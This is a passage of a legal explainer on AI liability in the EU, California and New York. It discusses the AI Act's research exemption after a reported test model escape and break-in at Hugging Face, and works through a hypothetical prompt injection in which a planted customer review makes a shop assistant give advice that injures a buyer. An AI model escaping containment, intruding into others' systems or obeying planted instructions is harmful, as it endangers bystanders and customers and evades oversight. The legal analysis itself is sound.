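- **Article 55 mentions development.** It requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the article covers only general-purpose models, so the exclusion in the definition may defeat this argument for a model that was never released.
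- **The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.** Hugging Face's computers were certainly real. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither.

MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs to change. The case for change is that a model can be dangerous before its release. Developers test their most capable models before anyone outside the company has used them, sometimes with safeguards removed to measure what the models can do. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that test and had no chance to decline the risk. A law whose duties begin at release gives bystanders less protection than it gives people who choose to use a model.

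The exemption has a sound purpose, though. A university shouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment, and society wants developers to look for dangerous abilities before release. If developers were fined for every failed test, some would test less or run only the tests they expected to pass.

A duty to contain dangerous tests would meet both concerns better than removing the exemption, because it would apply only to tests that could harm outsiders and would leave the choice of experiment to the researchers. SB 53 already does part of this by requiring a large developer's plan to cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

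The research exemption exempts a developer only from the AI Act, so a hacked company can still sue under ordinary national law. Criminal law applies less readily, because hacking offences usually require that someone intended the intrusion, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend it.

### Compensation for people harmed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is the most important change for victims. Under the 1985 rules it replaces, it was unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts it as one, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

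Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the product was probably not defective when it went on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the matter was within the manufacturer's control. For example, if researchers discover a new kind of attack in 2028 and a manufacturer could have protected its product but didn't, it can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe in 2027.

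A court can also help victims prove their case by ordering a company to disclose relevant records, or by presuming a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers matter for AI because the customer has no access to the weights or the logs. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. This usually excludes a stolen salary file or a fraudulent bank transfer. People can claim for a data breach under the GDPR instead, but a shop that loses money through its refund tool has to rely on its contracts and national law. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a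 paid product is responsible for the whole product, including the free part.

The Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still follow 27 sets of national rules.

American liability law is mostly state law, made by courts. Courts haven't settled whether software is a product, which matters because a victim of a defective product often doesn't have to prove negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether such claims are valid. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

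### An ignored patch

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant to furniture shops, which run it on their own computers. One shop buys it in January 2027. In March the developer finds that instructions hidden in a customer review can change the assistant's answers. It sends every shop a patch and a clear warning, but the manager of this shop never installs the patch. In June a prankster posts a review that makes the assistant tell a customer he doesn't need to attach a tall wardrobe to the wall. The wardrobe falls on him and breaks his wrist. He loses 10,000 in wages and medical bills, and a court values his pain at another 20,000. The prankster is liable too, but nobody can find him.

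**In the EU**, the manager probably hasn't broken any security statute. The assistant isn't high-risk, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't bind customers, and no personal data leaked. The shop may still be liable under national law for carelessness or for giving a buyer bad instructions, and the unread warning would be strong evidence against the shop.

The developer's liability depends on when the defect arose. If the assistant was safe by the standards of January and a new attack made it unsafe later, the patch should protect the developer, because the directive's preamble treats an owner's failure to install an update as beyond the manufacturer's control. If the assistant was already defective when sold, the customer could claim the full 30,000 from the developer despite the patch, to the extent that national law compensates for pain. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability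 when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. The developer could then try to recover some of the money from the shop.

The developer could also argue in its defence that bad advice about a wardrobe is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it had printed dangerous health advice. The customer would answer that the software itself malfunctioned when it followed a stranger's instructions. The customer's argument seems stronger, since the fault lies in how the assistant handles instructions rather than in a factual error, but the court has not decided the question for AI.

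**In California and New York**, the customer would probably sue both companies for negligence and add a product liability claim against the developer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not help him. The developer would argue that the real cause was the shop's failure to install the patch. That argument is weak if such a failure is foreseeable, and people often ignore patches. A better argument is that the developer acted reasonably by fixing the flaw quickly and warning everyone.

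The best-known American example is Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In 2017 it failed to install a patch for Apache Struts, a free software component, and attackers stole the data of about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. The volunteers behind Struts had published the patch about two months before the theft began, and they were not part of the settlement. The case shows how expensive ignoring a patch can be for a deployer. But no court decided how to divide the blame, because Equifax settled, and the case did not involve a company that had sold the component.

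Who ends up paying also depends on who has money. Suppose an American jury finds the shop 70% at fault and the developer 30%. In both states, either company may have to pay the whole 10,000 of financial loss. For pain, a defendant in California generally pays only its own share. New York generally applies that limit only to defendants who are no more than 50% at fault. The customer could then collect:

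| Place | From the developer alone, if the shop is bankrupt | From the shop alone, if the developer is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 30,000 if the assistant was defective when sold, perhaps nothing if it was not | Depends on national law |
| California | 10,000 + 6,000 = 16,000 | 10,000 + 14,000 = 24,000 |
| New York | 10,000 + 6,000 = 16,000 | 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000 |

The American figures assume that the customer wins on negligence alone. A successful product liability claim could make the developer pay more.

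With a hosted model, the developer would install the patch itself, so the shop could hardly ignore it and the developer would find it harder to blame the shop. The shop could be at fault only for its own choices, such as leaving on a setting that the developer had told it to switch off.
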